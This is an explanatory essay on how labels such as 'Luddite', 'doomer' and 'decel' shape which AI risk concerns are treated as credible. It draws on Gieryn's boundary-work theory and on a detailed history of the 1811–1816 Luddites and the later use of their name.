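# How anti-progress labels shape which AI risk concerns are treated as credible

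## What an anti-progress label does, and how boundary-work explains it

An anti-progress label presents a person or a concern as opposed to technological progress. "Luddite" is the oldest one still in common use, and comes from the English textile workers who broke selected machines between 1811 and 1816. Newer labels from arguments about artificial intelligence include "doomer", a usually mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and "decel", short for decelerationist, a hostile name for someone who wants AI development slowed. These labels are applied to company executives as well as to people who protest against their companies. Sociologists explain the purpose of such naming with a theory called boundary-work. The theory dates from 1983 and was not developed for AI, but it fits the AI debate well with a few changes.

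Stated neutrally, one concern in the news in September 2026 was that AI companies were improving their models faster than anyone was learning to prevent the harm those models could do, so the companies should slow down until prevention caught up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He expects that progress at the slower pace "will still seem fast".

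The labelled version appeared the same month, when President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", as Zachary Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks had already called the people behind the warnings the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Soon afterwards, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House, according to Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). In it, the adviser accused effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to AI safety research, of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also put Amodei at the movement's foundation.

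Trump also gave an ordinary reason, that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Amodei can answer that, but "hoax" and "doomer" are much harder to answer because they are about the speaker. Someone who hears Amodei's concern only through these labels has no reason to check whether prevention is falling behind.

### Three camps and their names for each other

Researchers and advocates in the AI safety camp are concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophic risks. The gravest of these is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics camp is concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Both fields began to take their current form in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Safety research began with alignment,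 the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Ethics research focused on principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and on the experience of the communities that AI systems affect.

AI safety and AI ethics have little contact as fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. The two fields still compete for attention, public awareness and funding, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

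The pro-innovation camp is a looser group of investors, companies, officials and think tanks who hold that slowing AI would do more harm than it prevents. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), and said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, an investor before he became an official, has warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race. The camp has a serious case, and one of its best premises appears in Amodei's own essay, which holds that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, people would also die because of a delay.

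| Camp | Main concern | Names it receives | Names and charges it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Loss of control, catastrophe | Doomer, decel, alarmist, Luddite | "AI capability deniers", for some ethics researchers |
| AI ethics | Present harms and who bears them | Luddite, "AI capability deniers" | Distraction, hype |
| Pro-innovation | The cost of delay | Boomer, booster, shill | Doomer, decel, Luddite |

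"Boomer" here means a techno-optimist, not an older person. A booster talks a technology up, and a shill does so for pay. These names attack a person's judgement or honesty but don't accuse them of opposing progress, so they are not anti-progress labels. They do give the listener a similar excuse to stop listening. So does the distraction argument, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Lennard (2026) makes this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and also accuses technology executives of getting very rich in the meantime.

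One warning can therefore draw nearly opposite accusations. Amodei complains of being accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the regulated firm). The accusations of hype and capture imply that he is too commercially minded, while "doomerism" implies that he is not commercially minded enough. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, treats such frames as resources that speakers can use when needed. A speaker can dismiss warnings about powerful AI as a Silicon Valley "marketing ploy", or dismiss worries about bias by saying that a computer is only as biased as its data.

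People also use the labels against their own side. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei told readers to "avoid doomerism". He meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash certain. Eight months later, Trump's allies had made Amodei the public face of doomerism.

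Critics can question alarm about AI without labelling the people who voice it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, compare some talk about AI to a "moral panic" but call the underlying anxieties genuine and justified. They argue that "AI" covers too many different technologies to be a sensible target, and that treating it as one autonomous thing supports the story AI companies tell about it. Readers can assess this argument without first deciding who is for progress.

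### Gieryn's theory

Philosophers and sociologists have long tried to say what separates science from everything else. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning and observation, Karl Popper proposed falsifiability (the requirement that some possible observation could refute a theory), and Robert Merton proposed the social norms of scientists, such as organised scepticism. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) reviewed these attempts and the evidence that they had failed, since the proposed traits have repeatedly been found outside science or missing within it.

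Yet people separate science from non-science all the time. Schools teach chemistry and leave out alchemy, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Jobs and money depend on these decisions, so where to draw the line is a practical problem for scientists, whether or not philosophers ever agree on a definition of science.

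So Gieryn asked instead which traits scientists attribute to science when they address the public and politicians, and what they gain by it. He uses the term "boundary-work" for scientists' practice of attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. He compares this to the use of a literary foil, as when readers understand Holmes better by contrast with Watson.

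His first example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, when British scientists had few posts and poor facilities. The churches held intellectual authority, and engineers got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs. Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, sceptical and free of emotion when he contrasted it with religion. He encouraged a proposal to make one hospital the focus of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. When he contrasted science with engineering, he made it sound like a different activity, one that was theoretical, pursued for its own sake, and no more in need of practical uses than Homer's *Iliad*. This second description supported the case for government funding, because if science was valuable only for its industrial results, the prime minister,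 Gladstone, could reply that industrialists should pay for it.

In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and their critics both called themselves scientists. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and George Combe was their loudest local advocate. He held that phrenology could settle religious and political questions. The city's anatomists took this as proof that a mission had corrupted his judgement. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that seemed to contradict Combe's theory of the cerebellum, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe invited the public to observe and judge for itself, while Hamilton wanted him to name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

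Combe did not get the chair of Logic at the university, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychology also excluded Combe, but it absorbed some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, which shows that a field can accept ideas while keeping out their advocates. The anatomists were right about the skulls. Gieryn's method does not depend on that, but it matters when judging labels, because a boundary can serve the people who draw it and still roughly match the evidence.

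Gieryn's remaining example was recent when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American research, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued in a report that university research produces basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware. The panel concluded that the damaging leaks come from elsewhere, such as equipment sales and espionage, and that most scientific communication should stay free. It blurred this sharp line between basic and applied science when it discussed funding, arguing that American technological leadership depends on university research and hinting that the government was underfunding it.

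Gieryn identifies three goals in these cases. Tyndall wanted expansion, meaning more authority in areas that clergymen and engineers already claimed. The anatomists wanted monopolization, and they kept authority and resources for themselves by defining a rival as an outsider, with words like "pseudo" or "amateur". The Academy panel wanted to protect scientists' autonomy, so it blamed people outside the universities for the misuse of knowledge.

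Gieryn draws on two sociological explanations of ideology, often presented as competitors, to explain why a speaker picks one description of science over another. In strain theories, associated with Talcott Parsons, an ideology is a way of coping with conflicting demands. In interest theories, associated with Marx, it is a weapon. Gieryn argues that strains make different descriptions available, because science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical, open to anyone's checking and reserved for experts. Speakers choose among these descriptions according to their interests, as Tyndall could do without making anything up.

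For this reason Gieryn declines to accuse any of his subjects of "bad faith". He argues that treating their statements as illusions concocted for gain would require assuming a cynical profession and an "unrealistically gullible public". People in the AI debate often forget this. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that was expected to break records when Amodei called for a slower pace. These facts don't show that either man is insincere or wrong.

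### When the boundary runs around "progress"

Gieryn could document how scientific institutions excluded Combe. Progress has no journals or university chairs, so people labeled anti-progress instead lose invitations, donors, meetings and the benefit of the doubt. These losses are harder to document and to attribute to the label.

"Progress" is more fully a term of praise than "science" is. It involves tensions between speed and reliability, between new powers and a fair share in them, and between what engineers can build and what people want, so people can honestly describe it in different ways. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and presents caution as the way to get the cures. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and presents slowness as an accelerationist position, using the line "Slow AI is smooth AI,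 smooth AI is fast AI". Like Combe, both dispute where the boundary lies and refuse to be placed outside it.

Others draw the boundary very tightly. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the terms of a demoralisation campaign "against technology and against life". That puts the ethics camp outside the boundary along with the safety camp, and would also exclude many bridge engineers, because managing risk is part of their work.

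An anti-progress label implies that the two sides disagree about values, with one wanting progress and the other not. In debates about existential risk, however, optimists and pessimists seem to differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found this by using language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the study covers only what they said aloud. If the finding holds more widely, "anti-progress" misdescribes the usual disagreement, though it fits some people better, such as anyone who would refuse AI however safe it became. *AI and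 The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) notes that people who resist AI now get called Luddites, generally as an insult, and argues that abstaining from AI completely under real economic pressure would take an extreme ideological commitment.

Gieryn expected to find boundary-work in occupations other than science, and *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* finds it among investors and technologists. Its 37 interviewees, who worked around AI in New York, set themselves apart from the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco, though they profited from the same grand expectations. Officials do boundary-work too. Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998) has a chapter on how the US Congress twice separated natural from social science.

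However, investors are protecting returns rather than a profession's standing, and officials can enforce the lines they draw. An anatomist who called Combe a pseudo-scientist needed a university to act on it, but an official who calls a concern a hoax may have a say in whether it gets a budget. In 1982 scientists sought autonomy by arguing for freedom from government control, whereas Sacks has argued from inside the government against controls on an industry. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he attributes many Americans' distrust of AI to a billion-dollar campaign by the "Doomer Industrial Complex" rather than to fear for jobs or privacy. If legislators believe that, they can discount the distrust as manufactured.

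### Attention, law and cause

Anti-progress labels might affect both agenda-setting and policy uptake. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get public and official attention and others do not. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, use the word "issuefication" for the process by which a matter becomes an issue, and they include cases where it fails to become one. Policy uptake is the adoption of a concern in laws, official mandates, budgets or standards. A concern can get heavy news coverage for months without any policy uptake.

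Conversely, officials can act on a danger while their colleagues ridicule the people who warn of it, much as psychology adopted Gall's ideas but excluded Combe. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration cited security when it opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government customers.

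To tell whether a label mattered in a particular case, one has to ask three things.

1. Who labelled whom, and to what end?
2. Which audience accepted the label?
3. What then changed, and what else could explain the change?

A speaker may use an anti-progress label to pursue one of the goals Gieryn identifies, which are to widen their authority, shut out a rival, or keep regulators away. The speaker may also use the label because they believe it is accurate, which it sometimes is.

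Acceptance of these labels is easy to overestimate. Trump made his "hoax" remark by speakerphone to a summit of technology executives, investors and founders, and the memo circulated in a White House already on poor terms with Anthropic. Agreement from those audiences is weak evidence of wider acceptance. Stronger evidence would be people with no stake repeating the label, or its targets starting to avoid whatever attracts it. There is some sign of avoidance at Anthropic, which has been working to distance itself from effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

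Showing that a label caused an outcome is the hardest part, as Gieryn's own paper illustrates. He suggests that Tyndall's ideology "seems to have improved the fortunes of science", and notes that by 1914 public money for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of civil spending. But Tyndall had been dead for two decades by then, and industrial rivalry with Germany is at least as good an explanation. The September 2026 episode has the same problem. On Basu's account, Trump had been an accelerationist from the start, attracted by the race with China, the building boom and the stock market, so a label he took up later cannot have caused his opposition to regulation. White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months before anyone circulated the memo. Curi and Caputo reported that AI safety had become a concern of both parties even as the president's allies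 were attacking doomerism.

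## What the Luddites wanted, and how the state answered

The Luddites broke machines and sent threatening letters, many signed with names such as "General Ludd", after Ned Ludd, who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicestershire in 1779. They were not a single organisation. Knitters around Nottingham, wool finishers around Huddersfield and cotton weavers around Manchester objected to different machines for different reasons, so whether the Luddites opposed technological progress depends on which group one means.

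The Luddites shared some very bad years. The British government's Orders in Council had barred trade with Napoleonic France and its allies, which cut off foreign markets for cloth. After several wet summers, the price of wheat reached 126 shillings a quarter in May 1812, double the average of the 1790s, according to Navickas in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, argues that machinery was not the main cause of the anger, because the attacks stopped once the government had withdrawn the Orders, food prices had eased and some employers had made concessions. But the government had also sent in soldiers and spies, so the timing can't show what caused the anger.

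### The framework knitters

A stocking frame is a knitting machine that one person works by hand. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* dates the first use of frames to around 1600, so knitters had made their living on them for about two centuries before they began breaking them in 1811. Many knitters worked in village cottages and small workshops, on frames they rented from hosiers, the merchants who supplied the thread and sold the stockings.

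The knitters wanted hosiers to pay the old rates, in cash instead of goods, and to stop hiring "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. They also wanted an end to "cut-ups", stockings sewn from pieces cut out of a large sheet of fabric knitted on a wide frame. A good stocking came off the frame in one piece, already shaped. The knitters believed that cut-ups, which were cheap and flimsy, were ruining the trade's reputation.

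In February 1811 knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and first disabled the frames without lasting damage by removing their jack-wires. They left the wires in local churches as security for the employers' good behaviour. On 11 March, after magistrates had dispersed a meeting of knitters in Nottingham, some of the crowd went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. A promise of better rates helped calm the unrest until the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames, on which they could employ women at lower wages. On 10 November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead, but the others got in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, leaving the ordinary frames alone.

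A Nottingham magistrate described the frame-breaking in a letter of February 1812, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. In many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work, so some hosiers had cut their rates and begun to undersell the others. The frame-breakers targeted those hosiers' frames and wide frames in general. They rarely touched other property, and when one of them took some cloth at Clifton, it was returned the next day.

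There were exceptions, and the magistrate admitted he could find no motive for some attacks. In January 1812 masked men with pistols and hammers broke five frames in George Ball's workshop at Lenton. According to the reward poster, all five were working at the full price, and Ball's workmen certified on it that they had no complaint. Luddites also broke some ordinary frames because women were working them, so protecting the trade partly meant keeping other poor people out of it.

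The knitters' letters often sound like court papers. Two of them threaten death or arson over what the machines were making. *Declaration; Extraordinary* (Luddite Bicentenary, 2011) reproduces a letter from November 1811 that accused Charles Lacy, a Nottingham lace manufacturer, of making £15,000 from "fraudulent" cotton net and reducing 700 workers to poverty. It gave him ten days to share the money among the men who had made cotton net in 1807, on pain of death. *The Luddites* (Russell, 1906) transcribes a letter in which one "Joe Firebrand" gave three men fourteen days to finish the "bad articles" on their frames before somebody burned down their houses.

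The knitters also thought the law was on their side. A royal charter of 1663 had given their Company powers to inspect goods and act against anyone selling bad ones. As recently as 1808, the Company had won a case against a man who set up shop without being a member. Binfield describes a declaration of January 1812 in which the knitters treated the charter as superior to the Act of Parliament that made frame-breaking a felony. No court would have agreed, but they were asking for rules that the state itself had once made, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they acted out of blind rage at machines.

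By the end of February 1812, the Luddites had broken 624 frames by Russell's count, or about a thousand according to The Victorian Web.

### Croppers and weavers

In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the machines themselves. They finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface, the nap, with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap mechanically and the shearing frame cut it. A Tudor law banned the gig mill until Parliament repealed it in 1809. Croppers could complain of poor quality too, and Binfield agrees that the shearing frame could not match hand work. But better rates would not have protected their work, because the new machine needed much less of their skill.

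The attacks began near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812, mostly on small workshops. Two weeks later, 30 or more people in disguise broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine at Linthwaite, according to a servant's sworn statement held by The National Archives. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again. Within a fortnight of the first raids, the Luddites had smashed most of the frames around Leeds that were not in the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them.

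Then they turned to the large mills. On 9 April some 300 people attacked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. Two nights later the soldiers and workmen defending William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds shot two attackers dead. On 28 April Luddites killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. After that they mostly raided houses for arms. From the start, some Yorkshire Luddites had wanted more than their trade back. A leaflet from early 1812 urged croppers, weavers and the general public to take up arms and "shake off the hateful Yoke of a Silly Old Man", meaning George III.

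If the Luddites had hated machinery in general, they might have been expected to attack other kinds too. People in Yorkshire feared they would attack threshing machines, but farmers seem to have imagined most of that threat. Navickas quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who recorded rumours that threshing machines would be next. Many of his neighbours dismantled theirs. Tomlinson thought this foolish, but he sat up with a loaded gun to guard his grain. On 10 May somebody burned a threshing machine at Soothill, a few miles away, and the postmaster of Leeds blamed the croppers for a fire of that kind the same night. Nobody ever caught the culprit.

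In Lancashire and Cheshire it is harder to tell what the rioters wanted, because weavers' objections to the steam loom can't be cleanly separated from hungry people's anger over the price of bread. The cotton weavers had first sought a legal minimum wage, but Parliament rejected the bill in 1808. A strike that year won a 20% rise, which employers soon took back. By 1812 steam-powered looms were adding to the pressure on wages. The looms stood in factories, so breaking them took a crowd, and the crowds often gathered over the price of food. In April 1812 rioters who had been protesting about food in Macclesfield went on to a steam-powered factory at Edgley, broke its windows, and later returned to smash the looms. Griffin finds relatively little machine-breaking in Lancashire before it gave way to arms raids and secret oaths.

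Luddites broke frames in the Midlands again in 1814, and in 1816 they wrecked the lace machines at a factory in Loughborough. Its owner, John Heathcoat, had been the business partner of Charles Lacy, whom the 1811 declaration had threatened.

### The hanging bill and the knitters' bill

Parliament considered two bills about framework knitting in 1812. The government's bill raised the penalty for frame-breaking from transportation (exile to a penal colony) for fourteen years to death. According to *Frame Work Bill* in Hansard, the official record of debates, opponents in the Commons argued that people who would not inform on a neighbour facing transportation were unlikely to do so if he faced hanging. One speaker warned that the death penalty would give frame-breakers a reason to murder witnesses. Supporters replied that a new death penalty would frighten people more than a familiar one.

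The poet Lord Byron attacked the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. According to Hansard, he said that one type of frame let one man do the work of many but made poor goods for export, known in the trade as "Spider work". He thought that in good times employers could have gained from such frames without harming the workers, but war had closed the export markets, so the goods rotted in warehouses while the men starved. Byron wanted an inquiry and some conciliation. The peers voted 32 to 17 against adjourning the debate.

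Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March 1812. It imposed the death penalty for breaking a frame or forcing a way into a building with intent to break one. If a frame was broken in the house of someone who didn't own it, that person had to tell the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. The act was due to expire in March 1814. No one seems to have been sentenced to death under it, because judges preferred older laws that already carried the death penalty.

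Force did more than the new act to suppress the Luddites. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, puts the number of troops sent against them at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. At Lancaster in 1812, juries acquitted dozens of men, and the government offered pardons to those who would swear loyalty. The courts were much harsher at York in January 1813, where more than 60 men faced charges. About 30 went free, but 17 were hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder, and others were transported to penal colonies.

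The second bill came from the knitters. Gravenor Henson and a committee of framework knitters lobbied for more than five months for a law against fraud and abuses in their trade. A Commons select committee heard the knitters in the spring and was sympathetic. Hosiers then petitioned to give evidence too. One of them, John Parker of Nottingham, admitted that the proposed rules would not affect his own business but still objected to regulation, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The Parliamentary Select Committee for the Framework-knitters Bill is reconvened* (2012).

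The hosiers persuaded the parliamentary committee on the framework-knitters' petitions that trade should "find its own level", and in its second report the committee recommended dropping some of the clauses on hosiery. It still agreed that employers were making unfair deductions from pay, and it wanted to keep rules for lace, partly to guarantee better quality. The report's text is in Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012).

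The Lords rejected the whole bill in one afternoon, on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that if employers had to pay a minimum wage, they would dismiss people whenever trade was slack. He compared the clause against poor-quality goods to a law banning worsted stockings in the belief that everyone would then wear silk. This was a good argument because a ban on cut-ups would have hurt buyers who could afford nothing better. The knitters could answer that buyers discovered the fault only when the stocking lost its shape, and that a rule against passing off bad goods as good ones would still let manufacturers use the machine to make sound ones.

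Lord Liverpool, by then prime minister, recommended "laisser faire" and added that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. The bill was about pay, fraud and quality, so his remark turned a dispute about rules into one about machines, much as an anti-progress label does. But Liverpool didn't use a label. He praised the motives of the bill's supporters, as did two other peers, including Lord Holland, who had fought the death penalty alongside Byron in February. The bill failed because both the knitters' friends and their opponents in the Lords believed in free markets, so nobody needed to insult the knitters to defeat it.

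### Bargaining, custom or resistance to productivity

Older writers tended to treat the Luddites as pitiable and wrong. Russell had some sympathy for them but called frame-breaking a "strange and pitiful madness" that destroyed the workers' own livelihoods. Hobsbawm disputed this view. He described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a normal way to pressure employers before trade unions could do so. He argued that the Midlands Luddites attacked frames, new or old, to force concessions on wages and other matters.

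Knitters had practical reasons to break frames. They were scattered across dozens of villages and had no strike fund, and strike-breakers could not use a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that one local firm was vulnerable to an ordinary strike because most of its knitters owned their frames and could withdraw their work. Firms that rented out frames had far more control over their knitters, and the clerk thought frame-breaking was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms.

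E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) did most to restore the Luddites' reputation, saw Luddism as more than bargaining. He argued that it arose at the "crisis point" when the state abandoned laws that had protected workers and imposed free-market economics on people who had never agreed to it. The years before 1811 fit this account well. Parliament repealed the old woollen trade laws in 1809, after weavers had sent mass petitions to keep and extend them.

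Adrian Randall looked for the ideas behind the protests in the customs of each trade. The history of the scribbling engine, a machine that prepared wool for spinning, supports this approach. Yorkshire workers accepted it after some early resistance because it fitted into the small workshops where men already did several jobs. Workers in the West Country, where scribbling was a separate occupation, fought it for much longer. The reason for the difference must lie partly in how employers organised the work.

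The opposing view is that the Luddites were resisting productivity itself, whatever reasons they gave. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky wrote in Project Syndicate (2014) that a temporary combination of rising prices and falling wages had ruined them and that they blamed the machines. A better argument for this view is that a shearing frame makes cloth cheaper because it needs less labour. A cropper who breaks the frame to protect his wages is opposing what makes societies richer, however reasonable his motive. Hobsbawm himself supplies some of the evidence. The Wiltshire wool finishers who rioted in 1802 did delay the machines, and a petition of 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war.

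Each side is right about some of the Luddites. Bargaining explains the Midlands well, where men spared the ordinary frames and asked for the old rates, but not Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted to get rid of the shearing frame. Hobsbawm partly concedes this when he names the wool finishers among the few groups who fought machines persistently. Navickas complains that labour historians have been too keen to treat the Luddites as a step towards trade unions or democracy, and she is probably right that many Luddites simply wanted their customary rights back.

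### Who lost, and for how long

During the debate on the hanging bill, Lauderdale assured the Lords that better machinery soon led to more demand for labour, and so helped the workers who feared it. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century. Lauderdale was right about the country in the long run, but wrong that workers would benefit soon. A knitter who was 25 in 1811 would have been 54 by 1840, with most of their working life over.

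Allen's figures are national averages, so they cannot show what machines did to croppers or knitters in particular. War and a fast-growing population also held wages down. The evidence that machines caused unrest is better for farming. In 1830, labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to work out which parishes had the machines, and found more riots there.

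That alone would not prove much, since farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil, because heavy soil made threshing machines more worthwhile and there was no other obvious reason for it to cause riots. The link between machines and riots still held. Rioting was rarer where labourers could find other work, and machines caused more of it where the enclosure of common land had already made people poor. This evidence suggests that the labourers who rioted had correctly identified one of the things hurting them. They also got some of what they wanted. Hobsbawm notes that they soon lost their wage rises but that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale.

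William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist of the time, changed his mind about machinery. In an open letter to the Luddites in 1816, he told them there could be no "solid opposition" to it, because employers would spend the wages they saved on other labour. After the Swing riots, he asked whether a parish wouldn't do better to have its own labourers thresh the corn.

### What their contemporaries said about them

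People accused the Luddites of opposing improvement while the attacks were still going on. The Lord Chancellor told the Lords in February 1812 that the disturbances came from a "mistaken notion" that improved machinery harmed the workers, and he claimed that it helped them. Byron mocked this opinion in the same debate, saying that the men, in the "blindness of their ignorance", had failed to rejoice at inventions that left them without work. His sarcasm suggests that his listeners had heard people say such things seriously.

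A handbill against machine-breaking, addressed to workers, appeared in Manchester in March 1812 and is now in The National Archives. It was signed "An Old Weaver", though the argument sounds more like a mill owner's. The writer told the story of ferrymen who rioted against a new bridge over the Thames, which saved thousands of people a slow and expensive ferry crossing. He wrote that machine-breakers were just as unreasonable, because cheaper cloth meant more customers and so more work for everyone. He admitted that a few people might lose by it, but asked what right they had to complain. He also told spinners and weavers that they should be the last to object, since machines now allowed their little children to earn a living.

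These writers and speakers accused the Luddites of misunderstanding their own interests. That charge is milder than being called an enemy of progress, and the accused can answer it with evidence. The charge of disloyalty was more dangerous. In 1808, after Parliament had rejected the minimum wage, the weavers of Royton in Lancashire issued a handbill urging others to stop their protests and obey the law. Even they complained that people had treated them as "enemies to our King and Country".

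## How "Luddite" became an insult, and who now claims the name

For more than a century after the York trials, "Luddite" referred only to the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816. The word may have begun as a compliment. In NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (June 2026), Binfield says the machine-breakers either called themselves Luddites or used the word as praise before the authorities took it over. The etymology site Wordorigins, in *Luddite* (2025), traces the word to a London Times report of 30 January 1812 about frame-breaking near Nottingham.

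The earliest use of the word in its modern, general sense on that site dates from February 1947, when the columnist George Sokolsky denied that it applied to him. Arguing against David Lilienthal, President Truman's choice to run the new Atomic Energy Commission, Sokolsky wrote that he wasn't suggesting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", only more regard for its social consequences. That October, the Washington Post compared the Luddites with James Petrillo, the leader of the American musicians' union, who was fighting record players and jukeboxes. But it pointed out that the Luddites had been destitute, while few of Petrillo's members were in danger of starving.

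Older etymologies, such as the one in Quword's *Luddite*, date the modern sense from the 1960s, roughly when it became common. Wordorigins reports that the word's use in Google's database of printed books rose 300-fold between 1960 and 2000, though it warns that the exact number is unreliable. It attributes the rise to the arrival of computers and to the word's broader meaning, which made it more useful.

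Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, told NPR that elites tied them to backwardness "from day one". The Lord Chancellor did make a version of that accusation in 1812, but people didn't start using the name against anyone else until more than a century later.

### Snow's intellectuals and Pynchon's reply

The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow did much to make "Luddite" describe an attitude rather than an act. In May 1959 he lectured at Cambridge on the gulf between literary and scientific people. In the part that Cambridge University Press lists as *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2014), he said that literary intellectuals had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, much less accept it.

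Snow argued that industrialisation was the only hope of the poor, and that wherever poor people had the choice, they left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. He could respect someone who personally chose to give up industrial comforts, but not someone who tried to impose that choice on people who weren't free to make it.

The writers Snow called Luddites had never worked a stocking frame or lost wages because of one. His use of the word kept the Luddites' hostility to machines but left out their quarrel with employers. The literary critic F. R. Leavis attacked Snow's lecture in 1962, in a rebuttal that Tanner Lectures' *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* calls "splenetic". Leavis later gave a lecture called "Luddites? Or, there is only one culture".

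The American novelist Thomas Pynchon (1984), in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, called Snow's use of the word "clearly polemical" and thought it let people accuse their opponents of being reactionary and anti-capitalist at once. He argued that a simple horror of new machines could not explain the Luddites' anger, because the stocking frame was already so old. He thought they resented the concentration of capital in each machine and the machine's power to put people out of work.

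Pynchon wrote that by 1984 people applied "Luddite" "with contempt" to anyone with doubts about technology, especially nuclear technology. He doubted that computers would provoke the same anger as knitting frames had, because writers were rushing to buy word processors. But he expected the next great challenge to come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

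### The "Luddite fallacy"

Economists gave the name "Luddite fallacy" to the belief that labour-saving technology causes lasting unemployment across the economy. The usual reply is that a machine makes a product cheaper, so buyers have money left over to spend on other things, which people must be employed to make. Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy* describes economists as almost unanimous on this, while allowing for temporary unemployment. In Aspen Institute's *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*, Walter Isaacson gives the popular version of this reply, which is that nobody would still have a job if machines destroyed more work than they created.

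The historical record mostly supports the economists. In 1964 a group of American public figures warned that computers and automated machines would need less and less human labour. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, median household income then rose about 75% by 2007, and women's median earnings more than doubled after 1969.

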